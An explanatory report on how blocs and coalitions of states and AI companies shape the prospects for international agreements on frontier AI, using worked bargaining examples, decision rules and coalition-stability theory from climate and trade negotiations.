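# How coalitions of states and of AI companies affect the chances of international rules on frontier AI

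## Who would have to agree on frontier AI rules, and what counts as a coalition?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that develops them. Diplomats now regularly discuss the risks of these systems. At the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Governments have produced many principles, codes and summit texts. Most of these deal with transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, and few would limit the development of frontier systems, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House. Whether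 governments go further depends partly on how they group themselves, because states rarely negotiate alone, and the labs form their own groups.

Who has to agree to a rule on frontier AI depends partly on which systems count as frontier. Most proposals define these by training compute, the number of arithmetical operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Compute roughly tracks capability, and inspectors can count and locate the chips that supply it. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that proposals for international agreements mostly set lower thresholds, ranging from 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil to 10<sup>25</sup> in a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI, a ten-thousandfold difference. A threshold at the top of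 this range would cover a small number of companies in very few countries. One at the bottom would also cover university groups and small firms in many more countries, whose governments would then have something to lose. The threshold also has to change as training methods improve, so the parties need a way to decide on revisions.

### Coalitions, blocs and deadlock

A coalition is a set of parties that coordinate their positions in a negotiation. The parties may be states, companies or a mixture, and they may work together for only a single meeting. A bloc is a lasting coalition of states that takes common positions on many subjects. Coalition structure is how the parties divide into coalitions and lone actors. It includes the number and size of the groups, who belongs to each, and who belongs to more than one.

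Take six states, A to F. States A and B host frontier labs, C makes machines that chip factories cannot do without, and D, E and F have neither. The same six can face each other in quite different ways:

- **All alone.** There are six positions to reconcile and fifteen pairs of states that might quarrel.
- **A, B, and a bloc of C, D, E and F.** There are three positions. The bloc has four votes of six, so it wins every majority vote, even against both states that host labs.
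- **A with C and D, against B with E and F.** There are two positions and three votes on each side. Neither camp can win a vote, and each has a frontier lab inside it.

The states have the same interests, labs and votes in all of these cases, yet the talks would probably run differently. Real structures are messier, since D might belong to the bloc and also have a security pact with A.

Deadlock is a negotiation that ends or stalls without agreement even though some deal would leave the parties better off. What a party gets if the talks fail is its no-agreement alternative, and it accepts only deals that are better than that. Suppose a deal is worth 5 to one state and 3 to another, and each gets 2 if the talks fail. Both would gain from the deal, so failure is a deadlock. If the first state would instead get 7 without a deal, it would lose 2 by agreeing, and the other state, which gains only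 1, could not make up the loss. Failure is then not a deadlock, because no deal would leave both states better off.

Wilkinson and colleagues use "deadlock" more loosely. They argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by international agreement when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot let third parties inspect confidential model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model). If they are right on both points, part of the present impasse is that no available deal is acceptable to both governments. New coalitions would then help only to the extent that they changed what the two governments can expect without an agreement, or found a form of inspection that China would accept. Wilkinson and colleagues place more hope in a crisis, which would make the consequences of doing nothing worse.

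### What an agreement could be

"Agreement" covers several instruments, and they differ most in whose consent they need.

A political declaration needs only the leaders who sign it. It creates no legal duty, so a head of government can usually sign without asking a parliament. For example, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which he launched with Norway's prime minister in September, had been signed by 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission when it was published. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Declarations are attractive because they are easy to sign, but this is also a weakness, since leaders may do nothing afterwards.

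A General Assembly resolution needs a majority of the states that vote. It can set up and fund UN bodies, and the Assembly created its scientific panel on AI this way. But a resolution is a recommendation to states and companies.

A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and two states are enough to make one. According to Scholefield and colleagues, PauseAI would bring in the United States and China first, then the European Union. By late November 2026, the United States and China had much less than a treaty. They had agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also had an understanding that no major military operation should start without a human involved, which the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions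 should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Under a framework convention, such as the UN climate convention, states first ratify a treaty with general aims and institutions, then negotiate protocols that contain the exact duties. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, favour this design for AI because states can join before they agree on details. However, states must consent twice, and one that ratified the general treaty can still refuse a protocol that would burden it. Villalobos and Maas recognise that a convention could be too broad, and propose listing the protocols at the outset with dates for negotiating them.

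A club is an agreement whose members keep some benefits to themselves or penalise outsiders. It needs only its members' consent, but it works only if they hold something that outsiders want. Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify states. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips and critical minerals, has the selective membership of a club, but it does not deal with the safety of frontier systems. Norway joined it in May 2026 (Norwegian Government, *Norway joins the Pax Silica initiative*, 2026).

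Companies can make commitments without any state's agreement. They consent, usually through their chief executives, and can change their minds later unless a law or contract binds them. Governments and companies now sign some texts together. Both signed the Paris call for AI safety and security of 9 November 2026, and the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports ten company signatories, while Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports seven.

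Some researchers think AI treaties will not be achievable for years and would instead build on what already exists, including technical standards bodies, the national AI safety institutes that test models, and regular summits. States and firms consent separately to each one they take part in, and none has to consent to all of them.

### How forums turn positions into decisions

A coalition's power depends on the decision rule. In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one vote. An ordinary resolution needs a majority of those voting yes or no. An "important question", such as a recommendation on international peace and security, needs two thirds, or 129 votes if every member votes. The G77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, has more than 130 members, so if they all voted together they could pass any resolution on AI without votes from rich countries.

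Many negotiations avoid votes and use a consensus rule, under which a decision passes only if no party formally objects. Consensus is less demanding than unanimity, because a state that dislikes a text can stay silent and let it through. But it allows even a small group to act as a blocking coalition, which can prevent an agreement but cannot bring one about alone. UN climate talks run by consensus because the parties never adopted a rule for voting on substance. If the six states above used consensus, the four-vote bloc could not outvote A and B, and any one of the six could block a text.

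The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose duties on all UN members without their individual consent. A resolution needs votes from nine of the Council's fifteen members and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. On 23 September 2026 the Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned at the meeting that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. As long as that is American policy, a binding Council resolution on frontier AI is very unlikely, no matter how many other states want one.

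To make a treaty, negotiators adopt a text, governments sign it, and each state then ratifies it under its own constitution. Signing alone does not oblige a state to carry out the treaty. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one. Presidents also make less formal agreements without that vote.

A treaty's text sets how many states, or which ones, must ratify it before it enters into force. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named states and has not entered into force because the United States, China and several others on the list have not ratified it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons required ratification by any fifty states, and it entered into force in 2021 without any nuclear-armed members. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases required 55 parties,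 including industrialised states responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's emissions in 1990. An AI treaty could use a similar rule based on computing capacity instead of emissions, and the percentage chosen would determine which states could block its entry into force.

### Where the capability is

The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in frontier AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the leading Chinese developers. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, which matter to their governments but are smaller. Wilkinson and colleagues put private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion and expected Chinese investment of $98 billion in 2025. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the American one counts only private money, and they predate the spending of 2026. According to data from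 the research institute Epoch AI, cited in the same paper, the United States hosts most of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, with China second. If that still holds, a Kyoto-style threshold of 55 per cent of computing capacity could not be met without the United States.

The supply of chips depends on a few more countries. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips on which labs train frontier models. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The American government uses export licences to control which chips China may buy. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that the most advanced chip available to China under licence was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, and that the Commerce Department had just moved to curb Chinese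 use of better chips in data centres abroad. Bessent, who speaks for the American side, added that China's own chipmaking was "probably many years behind". He was explaining why China had ordered so few H200s, but the low orders might equally mean that Beijing prefers to do without them.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify them. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average, compared with about one year in its estimate a year earlier. If the lag in late 2026 is still about three months, an agreement that covered only today's leading labs would hold back a dangerous capability for only a few months. To hold it back longer, the agreement would also have to cover the developers just behind those labs.

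Most votes in the UN General Assembly therefore belong to states with little frontier AI capability. The United States and China, which have most of the frontier labs, cast 2 of the 193 votes. Developing countries hold a majority and, as Wilkinson and colleagues note, mostly lack frontier systems and depend on American or Chinese technology. Taiwan, without which few frontier models would exist, has no UN seat. A large majority can pass a text that changes little at the labs. The United States and China could restrain most frontier development by themselves, but other states could still complain that they had no say. China, however, also negotiates alongside the G77, and states without labs have some influence because they can close their markets to products that fail a test.

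### Coalitions active in late 2026

Some states belong to more than one coalition. Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates are G77 members that signed the Finnish-Norwegian call at its launch. The group behind the call has since grown, with leaders from 31 countries joining its online meeting on 28 October, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026), which cites the Norwegian government.

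| Coalition | Who is in it | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| G77 and China | More than 130 developing countries | A standing bloc that negotiates jointly across UN subjects |
| Finnish-Norwegian group | 22 leaders at launch; 31 countries at the October meeting (Calea Europeană) | An open, non-binding call, mostly from middle powers (states without leading labs but with real influence) |
| US-China pair | The two states with most frontier labs | A dialogue on AI (Berkowitz) and an understanding on military use (The Straits Times) |
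| Paris call signatories | Several governments with seven (Libnanews) or ten (BetaKit) companies | A voluntary text that states and companies signed together |
| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI developers, with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as founders | An industry body for safety research and information-sharing |

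## How can a united bloc make a deal easier, and how can it cause deadlock?

States that negotiate as a bloc first settle among themselves what to ask for and what to accept, and then a representative speaks for all of them in the wider talks. Whether this makes an agreement more likely depends mostly on the internal talks, especially on how the bloc handles a member that disagrees.

### Fewer parties at the table

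Touval notes in *Multilateral Negotiation* that talks among many parties over many issues have a reputation for being complex and cumbersome. Part of the trouble is the number of pairs that may have a quarrel to settle. Twenty states make 190 pairs. If they form four blocs of five, there are ten pairs of states inside each bloc and six pairs of blocs, or 46 in all.

Other things being equal, a text is also more likely to pass when fewer parties must accept it. Suppose that all twenty states must accept a text, and that each independently accepts with probability 0.9. The chance that all accept is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 per cent. If four blocs decide instead, each with the same independent probability of accepting, the chance is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66 per cent.

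This comparison assumes that a bloc of five is no harder to satisfy than a single state. If all five members must agree, a bloc accepts with probability 0.9<sup>5</sup>, about 59 per cent, and the chance that all four blocs accept falls back to 12 per cent. If three members are enough, each bloc accepts more than 99 per cent of the time, and all four do so about 97 per cent of the time. Grouping the states therefore improves the odds only if the blocs can persuade or overrule their doubters.

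The assumption of independence is doubtful too, because states usually join a bloc when they already want similar things. In the extreme case where the five members of each bloc always think alike, there are only four independent decisions, and the chance of agreement is 66 per cent whether or not the states form blocs. So a bloc raises the chance of agreement most when its members start out with different views and have a way to settle their differences.

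Blocs also pool expertise. An AI treaty would probably need parallel working groups on compute thresholds, chip inspections and model testing, and a small foreign ministry may have only one official who can follow any of these subjects. If several such ministries trust each other's reports, each can cover a different group. A delegation that understands a proposal can accept it or suggest a change, while one that doesn't will often object as a precaution. But members come to depend on the state that covers each subject, which may have its own interests.

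A bloc can also make promises of consent more credible. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) described international negotiation as a game on two levels, in which governments bargain with each other and must then each get the result accepted at home. He used "ratification" for any such acceptance, formal or not. A government may break its word because it benefits from doing so, but it may also fail to deliver because its parliament, army or voters refuse. Putnam called this second kind of failure "involuntary defection" and argued that fear of it can prevent a deal just as fear of cheating can.

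Suppose a state that hosts labs must make a concession that leaves it 7 worse off, and will gain 10 if five other states all deliver what they promised, but nothing if any of them fails. If the five ratify independently, each with probability 0.9, all five deliver 59 per cent of the time. The expected gain is then 5.9, so the concession is not worth making. If a bloc can deliver all five together with probability 0.9, the expected gain is 9 and the concession is worthwhile. But this works only if the bloc can deliver. A chair who promises consent that members have not given adds to the uncertainty. Putnam expected a party that doubts the other side will ratify to demand a more generous side payment (something of value in return for consent).

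### How members' demands add up

When negotiators add or remove issues or parties, they can create or enlarge a zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal, but they can also shrink or destroy it (Sebenius, 1983, *Negotiation arithmetic*).

Suppose states with labs want to inspect data centres abroad, and a bloc without labs wants access to frontier models. Inspections would benefit the lab states by 4 units and harm the bloc by 3. Access would benefit the bloc by 5 and harm the lab states by 2. Each side would refuse the measure that harms it if that measure were proposed alone, but the two together leave each side better off by 2. Then a member of the bloc asks for technology transfer as well, which would benefit the bloc by 1 and harm the lab states by 3. The larger package would leave the lab states worse off by 1, so they refuse it. If the bloc insists,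 the talks end in deadlock, even though both sides would have gained from the smaller package.

A bloc may well insist on all its members' demands, because adding a demand to the list is often the easiest way to win a member's support for a common position. Putnam saw the same pattern inside governments. The group that cares most about an issue usually holds the most extreme view on it, and if each group sets the position on the issue it cares about most, the other side is almost sure to reject the whole package. In the American preparations for the Law of the Sea talks, for example, the Defense Department felt most strongly about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining rights. A president can overrule a department, but most blocs of states have nobody with the authority to overrule a member.

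A bloc's members may not want to reopen a mandate they worked hard to agree on. *What Single Voice?* (Meunier, 2000) reports that Hugo Paemen, the European Union's chief negotiator in the Uruguay Round of trade talks, complained that a mandate set at the lowest common denominator left him with little to offer, that the members' discussions gave away his bottom line, and that he could not move quickly in the final hours, when negotiators usually make their deals.

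A fixed mandate can even exclude texts that most members would accept. Putnam illustrates this with percentages of voters, but the example also works for a bloc of twenty states. There are two possible texts, North and South. Nine members want North and would reject South, nine want South and would reject North, and the remaining two prefer South but would accept either. In a straight vote against no agreement, each text wins by 11 to 9. But if the bloc must first choose one position, it picks South by 11 to 9 and instructs its negotiators to accept nothing else. If the other side can accept only North, the talks fail, although most of the bloc would have accepted it. Putnam concluded that an internally divided party may find it easier to make a deal than one firmly committed to a single policy.

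#### One member's demand becomes everyone's

In the earlier example, states D, E and F have no labs and state A has some. A offers each signatory the same access to its frontier models, measured in units of computing time, and can provide at most 4 units to each. D gains from a deal only if it gets at least 1 unit, E at least 2 and F at least 6. The agreement takes effect if two of the three sign.

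If the three negotiate separately, A offers 4, D and E sign, and the agreement takes effect without F. If they form a bloc that decides by internal consensus, the bloc cannot accept less than 6. A cannot offer that much, so nobody signs. D and E lose a deal they wanted, and F gains nothing.

The bloc could restore the deal in several ways:

- **A median rule.** The bloc asks for what its middle member needs, which is 2, and accepts the offer of 4. F still does better by staying out, but two signatures are enough. If the agreement needed all three, this rule would not help.
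- **An exemption.** The members agree in advance that those who want to sign may do so. The European Union has a procedure of this kind, called enhanced cooperation, and IP Quarterly counts the euro as a case of it.
- **A side payment.** D passes 2 of its 4 units to F. D then has 2, E has 4 and F has 6, so all three gain by signing. A could also offer F something worth 2 on another subject.

A drawback of side payments is that a member that expects one has a reason to withhold its consent. Meunier reports that Spain threatened in 1994 to veto the entry of Austria, Finland and Sweden into the European Union unless Spanish boats could fish in British and Irish waters. Two years earlier, Italy had held up a budget package to get a larger milk quota. If D learns that F received 2 units for holding out, D may claim that it also needs 6.

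When every member of a bloc prefers some change to none, a consensus rule gives control to the least ambitious member rather than the one that wants most from a deal, because the least ambitious member can block any demand that goes further than it likes. Like F, that member loses little if nothing happens. Under internal consensus, the bloc tends to take the position of the member with the best alternative to an agreement, whether that member holds out because it wants a lot or because it wants no change.

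### The bloc's rule and the forum's rule

The harm an internal veto does depends on the wider forum's decision rule. In the earlier example, twenty states form four blocs, and each state accepts a text with probability 0.9. Each bloc now casts all its votes together, and votes no unless its own rule produces a yes. Under a majority rule the text needs 11 of the 20 votes, so three of the four blocs must support it. The percentages below are the chances that the text passes.

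| | Forum decides by consensus (separate states: 12%) | Forum decides by majority (separate states: almost 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Bloc needs all five members** | 12%. Any state could have blocked the text alone, so the bloc changes nothing | 46%. One doubtful member turns five votes into a no |
| **Bloc needs three of its five members** | 97%, provided that outvoted members stay silent | Almost 100%. The text would very probably have passed anyway |

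Blocs hinder a deal most when the forum can decide by majority but every member of the bloc can veto the bloc's position, because this in effect requires consensus in a forum that does not otherwise need it. They help most when the forum needs consensus but the bloc can decide by majority, because the bloc can then outvote members whose objections would have blocked a deal in the whole forum.

When both the bloc and the wider body decide by majority, a united bloc can make a resolution easier to pass but also let a minority of states decide the outcome. In the UN General Assembly, a bloc of 130 that voted together on the basis of its internal majority could carry an ordinary resolution that only 66 of the 193 UN members favoured.

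The 97 per cent in the table holds only if outvoted members keep quiet in the forum and, when the text is a treaty, also ratify it. Koenig and Slapin (2006) studied the convention that drafted a constitution for the European Union. Earlier conferences had needed unanimity and had failed to make some important institutional changes. The convention made those changes under "qualified consensus", a rule somewhere between a simple majority and unanimity. Koenig and Slapin suggest that this rule may also have made ratification harder. French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution in 2005, so the easier drafting rule may only have postponed the veto.

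Even a regional parliament in Belgium can in effect block a European Union decision that needs unanimity, as ECFR's *Why less Europe is no Europe* pointed out when the Union's trade agreement with Canada was in trouble. One region cannot block a decision taken by qualified majority, which needs the support of at least 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population.

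The political scientist George Tsebelis calls any actor whose consent is necessary for a change a veto player. Adding a veto player never expands the set of changes that all of them would accept, but it doesn't always shrink it. Any offer of 6 units or more satisfies D and E as well as F, so removing D's and E's vetoes would make no difference as long as F kept its own. This qualifies the calculation with the twenty states, where every extra state lowered the odds because each might object for an unrelated reason. When the parties disagree mainly about one thing, such as the amount of access, the distance between the extremes matters more than the number of parties.

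States also form coalitions to block decisions. Hage (2013) suggests that in European Union negotiations, a plausible rule of thumb for a government is to join with others that hold similar positions until the group is large enough to stop a decision. David Lax and James Sebenius distinguish these blocking coalitions from those that can secure an agreement. A blocking coalition can leave the other parties without a deal, and they may change the text to avoid that, which sometimes produces a deal with broader support.

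A united bloc can also produce a deal that requires less. In their Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues warn that the UN's consensus process may reduce negotiations on AI to the lowest common denominator, a criticism others had already made of the UN's Global Digital Compact. Parties can easily accept a text that imposes no duties, so the odds of agreement calculated above can rise simply because the deal asks less of them.

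### Do tied hands win concessions?

The case for a rigid bloc is that it gets better terms. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, so he will refuse. If the seller knows this and would rather sell at $16,000 than not sell, he sells at $16,000.

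Delegates can bind themselves to a position with instructions they visibly cannot change, or with public pledges that would make any concession embarrassing. Schelling thought the advantage also went to the party that could point to many other negotiations in which a concession now would damage its position, and a standing bloc that negotiates across many UN subjects can always do so. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a government is using such a tactic. When the White House science adviser told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not drift toward global governance, he may have been binding his government in advance, or just describing its policy.

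Schelling also saw that if the seller has meanwhile bound himself to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale, even though both men would have been happy with any price in between.

Putnam calls the set of agreements that a party's constituents would ratify its win-set. A deal is possible only where the parties' win-sets overlap. Suppose a bloc wants lab-hosting states to pay into a fund for AI capacity. The lab states would pay up to $7 billion and the bloc would accept $4 billion or more, so they could agree on any sum in that range. If the bloc adopts a stricter ratification rule that raises its minimum to $6 billion, any deal must fall between $6 billion and $7 billion, which benefits the bloc. If the rule raises its minimum to $8 billion, the win-sets no longer overlap and the bloc gets nothing.

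A bloc that knew the other side's limit would stop at $7 billion. Usually it does not know. Suppose it thinks the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between $4 billion and $10 billion, and has to make one demand that it cannot revise:

| Demand | Chance that the lab states accept | Gain over the bloc's $4 billion minimum | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 83% | $1 billion | $0.83 billion |
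| $7 billion | 50% | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $9 billion | 17% | $5 billion | $0.83 billion |

A demand of $7 billion gives the bloc the highest average gain, but it fails half the time, even though a deal is possible in every case. A rigid mandate can therefore benefit the bloc while making an agreement less likely. Demands of $5 billion and $9 billion give the bloc the same average gain, but the $5 billion demand produces an agreement five times as often. A bloc that could lower its demand after a refusal would fail less often, but the other side would have less reason to believe its first demand.

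The risk of deadlock grows when two blocs can each commit to a fixed position. Suppose they are dividing something worth 10. If both stay flexible, each gets 5. If only one commits, it gets 7 and the flexible bloc gets 3. If both commit, they get nothing. A bloc that expects the other to be flexible does best to commit, and if both reason this way, the talks collapse. If each bloc instead commits with probability 0.4, neither can do better by changing its strategy, and deadlock occurs 16 per cent of the time. With two large camps, there may also be nobody outside them to offer a compromise.

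This fits fairly well with research on deadlocks edited by Amrita Narlikar. According to the University of Cambridge, the research identified the balance of power between negotiators and the domestic pressures on each of them as two recurring causes. Forming a bloc can affect both. States that would have had to accept a text if they negotiated alone can refuse it as a bloc, and their negotiators answer to the domestic pressures of every member instead of one.

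#### When rigidity works

Meunier's model of the European Union narrows the conditions under which tied hands should help a negotiator. She compares unanimity with qualified majority voting inside the Union in two situations.

When another state, such as the United States, asks the European Union to change its policy, under unanimity the Union can concede no more than its most reluctant member will accept. It therefore bargains hard, and an agreement is less likely. Under majority voting, the Union concedes more and an agreement is more likely. Schelling and Putnam described this trade-off between bargaining strength and the chance of agreement.

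When the Union is instead the party that wants change, its internal constraints win it no concessions, because the other side is content with the status quo. Unanimity weakens the Union, since the other side needs to win over only one member to have the demand dropped. Majority voting makes talks more likely to start, though in the basic model the other side still determines the outcome. Meunier makes an exception for cases where the Union can retaliate. Majority voting can then increase its bargaining power, because a single reluctant member cannot call off the threat.

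Her best evidence comes from farm trade in the Uruguay Round, where Europe's internal rules changed during the talks. European negotiators with fairly wide discretion reached an accord with the United States in 1992. France then revived the threat of a veto, and the final agreement was closer to French wishes. But similar rigidity had almost ended the round earlier.

The claim that rigid mandates win concessions is therefore only partly true. It applies best to a party defending an existing policy against someone who badly wants a deal. On frontier AI, states without labs are usually asking for something, such as access or restraint, and a rigid demand from them would have little effect unless refusing it left states with labs worse off. States with labs are better placed to use the tactic.

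The evidence is also thin. Meunier tested her model on three disputes. The model treats the Union's opponent as a single actor and assumes that everyone can see the members' preferences. She notes that earlier empirical studies found that negotiators seldom exploited their own internal divisions. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling misrepresented the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam, which he had used to illustrate his approach. The risk of failure is easier to establish, because no deal is possible between two fixed positions that do not overlap.

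Some blocs can avoid part of this dilemma, because the features of a mandate can vary separately. Meunier borrows a distinction from Kalypso Nicolaïdis between flexibility (how much the instructions allow), autonomy (how closely the members supervise the talks) and authority (whether the negotiator can deliver what she promises). A bloc that wants an agreement could give its negotiators broad instructions and make sure that its members will honour the result. It should avoid combining narrow instructions with little authority, because the other side would then have to make large concessions in return for a promise that the members may not keep.

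### Members that belong to two camps

So far each state has belonged to a single bloc. Suppose instead that D belongs to the bloc with E and F but also has a security pact with A. A deadlock would strain D's relations with A, so D has an extra reason to press F to lower its demand. D may also know that A cannot go above 4 units. If F is holding out because it thinks A is bluffing, D could help by telling F this, because F has more reason to believe a fellow member than to believe A.

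Overlapping membership also means that different issues can divide the parties in different ways. Putnam argued that when divisions inside countries cut across the division between them, a negotiator may find silent allies on the other side. His main case is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies and the United States agreed to free its oil prices. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted what the other countries were asking for but could not have got it without the international deal. Similarly, a state that sides with one group on inspections and another on access can look for a package that both would accept.

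But a member with outside ties can also pass information out of the bloc. D might tell A that E would settle for 2 units, which would leave A little reason to offer 4. A can also use D to divide the bloc. Meunier describes how an opponent might win over one European state by promising a large public purchase or a favour on defence, and have that state veto the Union's demands. If the bloc decides by consensus, A needs to win over only D. Under a majority rule, A would have to win over several members, so the bloc can tolerate more outside ties before it loses its ability to act.

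Much therefore depends on whether the other members know about D's ties and trust it anyway. If they do not trust D, they may stop telling it their real limits, or agree on their position without it. D then loses the knowledge and influence that made it useful as a go-between, and the bloc has one more disagreement to settle before it can bargain with A.

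## Once formed, will a coalition hold and grow?

A coalition can fall apart even after its members agree on a position. States can usually withdraw from international agreements. If no outside authority enforces an agreement, it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Economists have studied this mostly for pollution, where the main temptation is to free-ride, or benefit from other states' cuts without making any. Their results apply only partly to frontier AI, because a state outside an AI agreement may try to overtake the members instead of relying on their restraint.

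### Why stable coalitions are often small

The standard test of stability comes from a 1983 study of cartels by Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues. *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* (Finus 2008) describes how economists apply it to treaties. A coalition is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. Each state assumes that no other state will join or leave in response to its own move, although the remaining members may change their policies.

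In a simple example, ten identical states can each comply with a set of rules or ignore them. When a state complies, it loses 5, and each of the ten states, itself included, gains 2. A state acting alone would lose 5 to gain 2, so it ignores the rules. If all ten comply, each gains 20 and loses 5, for a net gain of 15.

Some of them could form a coalition whose members do whatever is best for them jointly. Two members would each give up 5 and gain 4, so they wouldn't comply. With three members, each would give up 5 and gain 6, so they would comply.

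| Members of the coalition | Each member gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (they do not comply) | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 (the other two stop complying) |
| 4 | 3 | 6 (the other three carry on) |
| 7 | 9 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 | 18 |

The only stable coalition of complying states has three members. None of them wants to leave, because a departure would end the arrangement. No outsider wants to join, because it already gets 6 without complying and would get only 3 as a fourth member. In any larger coalition, a member does better by leaving. The three-member coalition gives the ten states a total of 45, out of a possible 150. Having no states comply is also stable, since one state cannot start a coalition by itself.

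Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two models and found in both that self-enforcing agreements can do little when many countries share a resource. The same is true in the example, where raising the number of states from ten to a hundred leaves the stable coalition at three members and cuts the share of the possible gain it secures from 30 per cent to 3 per cent.

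Stable coalitions can also be smallest when states would gain most from cooperating. The next table uses the same ten states and cost of 5, and varies only how much each state benefits when one of them complies.

| Benefit to each state | Size of the stable coalition | Each state's gain if all ten comply | Share of the possible gain that the stable coalition secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7 | 3 | 70% |
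| 2 | 3 | 15 | 30% |
| 4 | 2 | 35 | 20% |

The more compliance is worth, the fewer members it takes to make complying worthwhile, and any member beyond that number can leave knowing that the others will continue. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) calls the general pattern the "small coalition paradox" and reports that studies almost always find coalitions to be either small or so shallow that members do little more than they would have done anyway.

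#### Threats and payments

Some theorists are more optimistic. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts the thesis that stable coalitions are small with a rival thesis that all countries can form a stable coalition. Much of the disagreement is about what the other states do when one leaves. If nine states would abandon the rules as soon as the tenth left, the tenth would stay, because leaving would reduce its payoff from 15 to 0. But the departure alone would reduce each remaining state's payoff by only 2, and abandoning the rules would reduce it by another 13, so it is hard to believe that the nine would abandon them. Finus thinks that models with such strong punishments explain little about the trouble real environmental agreements have had.

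Side payments look more promising. *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) found that stable coalitions tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Members can use their own gains to pay others to join, but this requires some form of commitment.

The example of the ten states shows why. A fourth member would be 3 worse off inside than outside, but its compliance gives the first three members 2 each, or 6 in all, so they can pay it 3 and still gain. If they recruit all seven outsiders this way, each of the seven ends up with 18 and each of the original three with 8, up from 1. But any of the original three could then get 18 by leaving. The scheme works only if something other than immediate self-interest keeps them in, such as a domestic law that is hard to repeal.

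Payments can also give members something new to quarrel about. In an example from Nordhaus, three regions share a gain of 300 equally, and a majority can change the shares. Two regions can then agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can respond by offering one of the two a better deal, and the bargaining can go on without end. Nordhaus therefore leaves payments out of his own proposal.

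### Several small coalitions instead of one

If three states can sustain an agreement, others can form their own. Once the first three comply, each outsider gets 6. If three of the outsiders form a second bloc, six states comply and each new member gets 7. The four that remain outside get 12 each. If three of those four form a third bloc, each gets 13, nine states comply, and the tenth gets 18.

The three blocs would last only if no member wanted to leave or switch blocs and no outsider wanted to join one, as Finus, Sáiz and Hendrix (2008) explain in *An empirical test of new developments in coalition theory*. A member that left its bloc would get 12 instead of 13, because the other two would stop complying. If it moved to another bloc, it would get only 9, because its old bloc would still collapse. The tenth state would lose 3 by joining any bloc. So the arrangement is stable, and it secures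 a total payoff of 135 out of a possible 150. A single coalition of nine would bring the same compliance, but each member could raise its payoff from 13 to 16 by leaving, because the other eight would keep complying.

In most theoretical studies that assume identical countries, several agreements do better than one. Finus and Rundshagen (2001), in *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Global Pollution Control*, extended the usual model to allow more than one coalition, and Finus later counted their work among the studies that favour several coalitions. He reports the same conclusion from Asheim, Froyn and colleagues (2006), who compared regional agreements with a global treaty in *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control*. Their model is a repeated game in which states can punish a breach in later rounds, but a punishment is ruled out if all the parties would prefer to call it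 off.

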